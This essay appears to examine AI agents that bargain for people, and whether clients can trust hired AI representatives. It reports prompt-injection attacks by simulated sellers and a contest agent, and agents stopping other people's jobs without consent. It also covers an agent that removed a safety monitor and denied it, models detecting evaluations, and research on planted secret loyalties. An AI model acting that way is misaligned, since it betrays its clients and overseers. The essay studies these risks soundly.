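When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, they chose worse from longer lists. Going from three search results to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The cut was 44 per cent with GPT-5, though the researchers had set it to do as little reasoning as possible. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found.

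The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. The businesses in this test seem to have been identical, so the first offer may have been as good as any other. But an agent with this habit would miss a better offer that arrived later, and a business could win customers by answering faster instead of charging less.

Some businesses in the simulation invented awards, spread rumours about competitors or hid commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions, a technique called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had hidden the commands. In the contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that won the most value for itself also used prompt injection, to make its opponents reveal their bargaining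 positions. The other agents rated it among the most unpleasant to deal with.

*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) set agents 291 tasks that required filling a basket within a budget, using coupons. The best of 22 set-ups completed 61.2 per cent. An agent could stay within budget and still fail, for example by choosing the wrong goods. In Project Deal, one employee's agent kept to its budget but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

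### Text written by other models

A client might also lose because the other side's agent prefers text written by AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They used 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, each with one description by a person and others by five language models. The same models then chose between a human description and a model's.

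The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, but human judges chose them only 36 per cent of the time. This makes it harder to argue that GPT-4 had simply written better descriptions.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. On average, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed an advantage of five points. So the five models seem to share a taste for AI-written text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him an interest in the question, but his figures come from the original researchers' public files.

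Several models also tended to choose a description by its position. One took the first description in 92 per cent of trials and another in only 11 per cent. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so this tendency mostly pushed the results towards an even split and may have made the preference look smaller than it was.

Findings from later studies differ on how general the preference is. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models judging summaries preferred those written by other models to those written by people, especially when the two differed most. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which tested literary style, models that did not know who had written a text chose the AI version about half the time. They chose it about 40 per cent of the time when it was labelled as AI-written, and about 60 per cent when it was wrongly labelled as human-written. *Same Text,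 Different Filename* (2026) found that the effect of such labels varied between documents.

The preference is therefore well supported for product descriptions and summaries, but not for all writing. The five models that Laurito and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier. The experiments suggest that a seller who writes his own advertisement could lose customers to one whose agent writes it. None of them involved bargaining, so they do not suggest that an agent would accept a worse price from another agent.

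People may have the opposite bias. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which the game labelled human players as either human or AI. Players labelled human offered about 3.3 points to opponents labelled human and 2.4 to opponents labelled AI. The gap was similar when the game described the AI as a delegate. In agreements between two players, those labelled human earned about £0.07 more. The sum is small, but it suggests a client could lose something by sending an AI agent to bargain with a person.

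### One agent each, or one for everyone

In the tests described so far, an agent usually faced one opponent or a market of sellers. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied people whose agents had to share something. They built 77 simulated scenarios and used newer models than most of the other tests, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In each scenario, they compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each person, that could message each other.

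In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing allowance too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed their corrections added to a shared program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients contacted a clinic with a full calendar, so booking one of them meant moving another patient's routine appointment.

| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for all | One agent each |
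|---|---|---|---|
| Computing allowance: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Program deadline: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: urgent patient booked in time and the other rebooked | Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

The teams did worse in every setting, partly because many agents did nothing. As the group sharing the computing allowance grew from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. This usually raised the group's total, but it left people who had not agreed to it worse off.

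The single agent had an advantage because it could see every request. In the clinic, its lead over the teams almost disappeared for some models when each patient gave all the facts in one call. But missing information does not explain all the failures. When patients spread the facts over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80 per cent of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time.

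In the fourth setting, groups of four to 16 people shared a food order or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made an unsupported claim about a person. However, Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, and nobody checked its judgments against human opinion.

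Agents that run on the same model may also make the same choice at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents shared a resource that could complete eight jobs. Groups using Gemini completed about five on average. When the researchers gave each agent a different number, which helped the agents choose differently, the average rose to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number helped the Gemini groups little and made another model's groups do worse. These agents did not each serve a different person, but people who hired the same model could run into the same problem.

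Paliskara and colleagues found remedies for each setting. In the clinic, the Opus 5 teams' success rose to 95.3 per cent when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, finish the booking before ending the call and act on information from relatives. A single agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time. With a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first, groups of four and eight used the computing allowance better than a single agent did. For shared orders, the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73 per cent then succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers simply ran them again. Each remedy needs someone who can instruct every agent or change the shared system, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that people cannot count on having such a person.

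## Could people rely on hired AI representatives among AI systems?

Siam hired foreign lawyers because few people in Bangkok knew the law its treaties depended on. Ordinary people may be in a similar position if AI systems do most of the world's bargaining. Someone disputing an insurance bill could face a system that compares thousands of clauses in seconds, and would struggle to see what it was doing or why. One proposal is that people hire their own AI systems to argue for them.

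Hired AI representatives have some advantages over Siam's foreign advisers. The Siamese government took about two years to replace Rolin-Jaequemyns, but a company can start another copy of an AI system almost at once. A copy also costs far less than a Harvard professor, so tenants and small shopkeepers could afford one too.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, apply the idea to online life. They distinguish a go-between, who moves back and forth between two parties, from a representative, who acts for one of them, as a lawyer should. Their "agent advocates" would act only for the person using them and could run on that person's own computer. By default, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect "platform agents" that serve the companies already dominating search, shopping and social media, because those companies have the users, the data and billions in AI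 investment to recover. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) extends the idea to politics. It suggests that AI systems could represent people in public deliberation and lawmaking that people cannot handle themselves, though it doubts that AI should replace them completely.

The proposal rests on five premises:

- The powerful AI systems belong to rivals, so an advocate has room to work between them.
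- People still have something to pay and trade with.
- The representative is loyal to the client.
- The client can judge the representative's advice.
- The other side listens to argument.

### Room between rivals

Siam could exploit the rivalry between Britain and France, but Korea had no similar rivalry to exploit in 1905. By that comparison, people need several competing owners of powerful AI, none of them able to dictate terms.

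It is uncertain whether several leading AI developers will remain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, expects fewer as training costs rise, AI speeds up AI research and governments merge projects. But it also cites a dataset of the most expensive models in which only four groups appear between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty after that. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay that is fairly optimistic about defences, still considers it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

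Having several companies would not help much if each controlled access to its own market. Kapoor and colleagues point out that eBay already blocks buyers and sellers from exchanging contact details. If a marketplace admitted only its own agents, a client's representative could not make an offer there. They therefore call for open technical standards, rules against shutting out competitors, and public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own.

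The most serious objection comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, people may keep nominal authority while losing real influence through ordinary competition, without any single AI system going wrong. Suppose a bank's managers read every loan file before signing. If a rival's AI system decides in seconds, the managers will lose customers unless they start signing without reading. Giving each manager a loyal AI representative would not prevent this, because each manager would still have a reason to let the representative decide.

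Like the rivalry between Britain and France over Siamese land, rivalry among the owners of AI systems would help people only if the owners were competing for something people could withhold.

### Something to trade

Most people bargain mainly with their work. If AI systems did most jobs, people would have to bargain with savings, property and votes, and many have little savings or property. Strobel could negotiate better terms for the land Siam gave up, but he could not give Siam more land to bargain with. An AI representative likewise could not give people more to bargain with.

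*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses this problem in its defense of what it calls the A-corp, a human-owned company through which AI agents would act. Critics could object that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment. The paper responds that critics would need to offer an alternative, since the money from automating work will go somewhere. It argues that politics can address other losses of power, because people will still elect representatives and regulate AI.

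The point about money is fair, and a person with a share in such a company could afford a representative. But people without shares would depend on taxes or public benefits, and therefore on politics. For them, the reply assumes that formal authority will still carry influence, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute. Korea's emperor kept his throne for more than a year after Japan took over his foreign relations, but he could no longer send a minister abroad to speak for him openly. Votes would give people more influence than the throne gave him, as long as officials could understand AI companies well enough to regulate them and were strong enough to enforce the rules.

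### Whom the representative answers to

An AI system is loyal if its actions advance the client's interests when those conflict with someone else's, even if it feels nothing. But an AI representative usually answers first to the company that built it.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the order in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports on the October 2026 version. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within both sets of limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists all the levels, and the table adds invented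 examples from a shopping agent.

| Level | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec itself | Do not break the law |
| System | OpenAI | Extra limits for young users |
| Developer | The business that built the agent | Show our partner sellers first |
| User | The client | Find the cheapest seller |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can change | Avoid swearing |
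| No authority | The other side's messages and web pages | Accept this offer now |

If the client wants the cheapest seller and the developer wants partner sellers first, the developer's instruction prevails. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 text that users may not know what the developer has told the model, and that users and developers may have different goals. It gives developers this latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose customers. But customers have to notice a problem before they leave over it, and in Anthropic's Project Deal people rated the deals made by weaker and stronger agents about equally fair.

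An AI representative can answer to a higher authority without betraying its client. Human lawyers may not forge documents for their clients either, and most of OpenAI's root rules are prohibitions of that kind. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That is a statement of intent, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Still, a client who reads it knows more about whom the representative serves than Phya Suriya could learn about a candidate from his nationality.

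Clients can also move up the ranking by building directly on the model. They are then both developer and user, and only OpenAI ranks above them. A trade union or tenants' association could do this for its members. Its representative would be more like Denny, whom the Korean court could replace, than like Stevens, who kept his post with Japan. But OpenAI could still change or withdraw the model, and the new Spec requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

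The law on human agents offers another protection. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers. If a client allows $60 for a pair of shoes, the agent might buy them from a favoured seller for $55 when another shop sells the same pair for $45. The client may be satisfied because the shoes were within budget. Under agency law, though, an agent owes its client loyalty, and the lost $10 counts as a harm.

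The client in this example would probably never sue, because nothing looked wrong. A regulator could do better by sending the agent thousands of test orders and comparing the prices it paid with the prices on offer, which nobody could have done with Strobel.

### Hidden loyalties

People can at least learn from published ranks whom to distrust, but Forethought's report is about secret loyalties. It compares an AI system with such a loyalty to a spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. According to the report, the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also be behind it.

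Forethought mainly worries about coups, in which such systems spread through governments and armies. An ordinary client has more to fear from a small bias. For example, a representative might settle for slightly too little whenever the other side is its maker's business partner. This bias could be even harder to spot, since a slightly low settlement looks much like an ordinary one.

In April 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. It expected this to become easier as AI systems took over building new ones, leaving fewer employees to notice. Auditors might also have weaker AI than the company they were checking, or too little access to its models. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, researchers have since built small models with narrow hidden loyalties, which auditors could not identify by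 questioning the models.

A loyalty can also appear without anyone planting it. In July 2025 observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Even if that is true, a client in a dispute with one of Musk's companies would have reason to worry. An AI can also disobey in more ordinary ways. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, recalls OpenAI's report that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

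Planted loyalties may be manageable. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that each one favours a particular person or group, so testers have something definite to look for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the most likely beneficiaries at about 25 people, or up to 2,000 counting everyone with inside access. Commercial bias is even simpler to test for, because a tester can give a representative the same dispute twice, changing only the name of the opposing company, and see whether the settlement changes.

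### When hiring pays

How sure a client needs to be of a representative's loyalty depends on what the client could get alone. Suppose a dispute is worth 100. A client who bargains alone gets 20, one with a loyal representative gets 50, and one with a disloyal representative gets 5. If *p* is the chance that the representative is loyal, a client who hires one gets an average of 50*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 45*p*. This is more than 20 only if *p* is above one-third.

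| Chance that the representative is loyal | Average result | Compared with 20 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Worse |
| 33⅓% | 20 | The same |
| 60% | 32 | Better |
| 90% | 45.5 | Better |

A fee raises the chance of loyalty needed to make hiring a representative worthwhile. With a fee of 6, the chance must exceed 47 per cent. The threshold falls when clients would do badly without a representative. If AI systems on the other side became so good that an unrepresented client got only 8, hiring a free representative would be worthwhile once the chance of loyalty passed about 7 per cent. People with few alternatives would therefore be right to hire representatives that were probably disloyal, so the popularity of AI representatives would be poor evidence that they deserved trust.

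Hiring one model many times can also be riskier than hiring many lawyers, even when the average result is the same. Suppose 1,000 clients each hire a different lawyer, and each lawyer is 80 per cent likely to be loyal. About 800 clients get 50 and 200 get 5, or roughly 41,000 in total. If all 1,000 instead use the same model, which is also 80 per cent likely to be loyal, the expected total is still 41,000, but there is a one in five chance that every client gets 5. The total would then be 5,000, a quarter of what they would have got alone.

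### Second opinions

In 1904 Siam's ministers asked Strobel to review a loan that a British adviser was arranging. An AI representative's client could similarly ask another system to review a proposed settlement, but approval from a copy of the representative would add little. Suppose the representative is 60 per cent likely to be loyal. If it is loyal, both systems will recommend a good settlement. If it is disloyal, it will recommend a bad one, and a copy with the same training probably will too. Since the two systems would probably agree in either case, their agreement leaves the chance of loyalty at about 60 per cent.

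A copy of the representative may catch an arithmetic error, and if a developer's hidden instructions biased the representative, a copy without those instructions might reveal the bias. But people cannot expect a copy to reveal a bias that came from the training it shares with the representative.

Another company's model is a better reviewer, but only if the client can trust it. Suppose it is also 60 per cent likely to be honest with the client, independently of the representative, and that a dishonest reviewer contradicts a loyal representative but backs a disloyal one. The reviewer would expose a bad settlement in 24 cases out of 100 and wrongly object to a loyal representative in another 24. The client could not tell these cases apart from the disagreement alone. A client who dismissed the representative after every disagreement and bargained alone would average 28.4, less than the 32 from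 never asking for a review. The average rises above 32 only when the reviewer is more than 75 per cent reliable, and at 95 per cent it reaches 36.8.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a reason to expect that kind of reliability. One person is unlikely to have planted a loyalty in every leading company's models, so a rival company's model probably has no stake in the case. The argument is weaker if the fault comes from training methods that all the companies use, because every model may then share it. It also fails if one company's model becomes so advanced that no other company's model can follow its reasoning.

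### What lawyers had that AI systems lack

AI representatives have some advantages over human lawyers. A client, or an association acting for many clients, can test an AI representative on thousands of invented disputes before trusting it with a real one. If it does well, everyone can use the same representative, whereas only one government at a time could employ Denison. Its maker can also train it to be loyal, and the client can keep a record of every message it sends, while Denison burned his drafts.

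But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that models can sometimes detect an evaluation, so good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. To deal with a related problem, OpenAI's new Spec requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

Siam's advisers had careers to return to and reputations to protect, and an AI system does not obviously have either. *How to Count AIs* suggests that owners might one day pay AI agents a sort of salary by letting them use some company assets for their own goals. This might give an agent something to lose, but only if it had its own goals, which would be another reason to doubt its loyalty.

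Continuity is also harder to get with AI representatives. Denison stayed for 34 years, but AI companies can rewrite a model's rules every time they replace the model. Mowshowitz notes that in October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody could override, to the user level. The change probably matters little in practice, since users could already permit most side effects, but clients had no say in it.

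### Judging the advice

Siam's most lasting answer to advice it could not check was to train its own diplomats, which took about twenty years. AI could make such training easier. A representative can explain a clause as often as the client likes, and the client can test the representative on old disputes whose results are known. Under the new Spec, GPT should also point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but should not treat its own prediction of what the user would want as the user's decision. Strobel would have broken the second rule when he offered Britain the Malay states before the King had agreed. *The Veto Variable* argues that a single agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare, and no competitors, could find it rational to leave people a veto with no real force, so the rule matters even for a well-meaning system.

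But people may not want the training. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and costly and delegate more of it. People then lose the skill to judge the decisions and finally the ability to contest them. The argument concerns governments around 2049, but it fits private clients too. Siam had strong reasons to learn because foreign advisers were expensive and hard to replace. Clients with a cheap AI representative that is always available have much less reason to learn.

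People can rely on advice without losing control, and most who follow a doctor's advice are better off for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes deference from disempowerment and identifies competition as a greater concern, because teams of people and AI systems may outperform people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. A union whose negotiators rely on AI might win higher pay every year but gradually stop raising subjects the AI rarely suggests, such as night shifts, and its members might not notice for a long time.

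People could rely on AI representatives more easily if they had more time to learn how to use and check them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose power. A crisis or a new law that interrupted this progress would give clients more time. Without an interruption, they would be trying to learn skills that changed every few months.

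### Getting the other side to listen

Sayre succeeded in 1925 partly because he dealt with governments that could change policy rather than with their diplomats in Bangkok. A client's representative may only be able to reach a counterparty without that power. For example, an insurer's AI system might follow a good argument but still be unable to offer more than its instructions allow. A useful representative would need some way to reach the people who set those limits.

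An AI counterparty may still be easier to persuade with facts than a busy official, since it can read the whole file. The Spec's ranking treats text from the other side as information without authority, so a model that follows the Spec should consider a seller's reasons but ignore commands hidden in the seller's web page. Some of the weaker models in the tests failed to do this.

France could refuse to arbitrate with Siam, but in a country with working courts an insurer cannot refuse to appear in court. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* predicts that law will be a key means of protecting human participation from competitive pressure and of keeping AI systems aligned with the people they replace. It also expresses the hope that AI systems representing the public would bring the law closer to people's interests than occasional elections do. This would be hardest to achieve with a bill on AI companies'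 duties to their users, because the systems representing the public would answer first to the companies the bill was meant to regulate.
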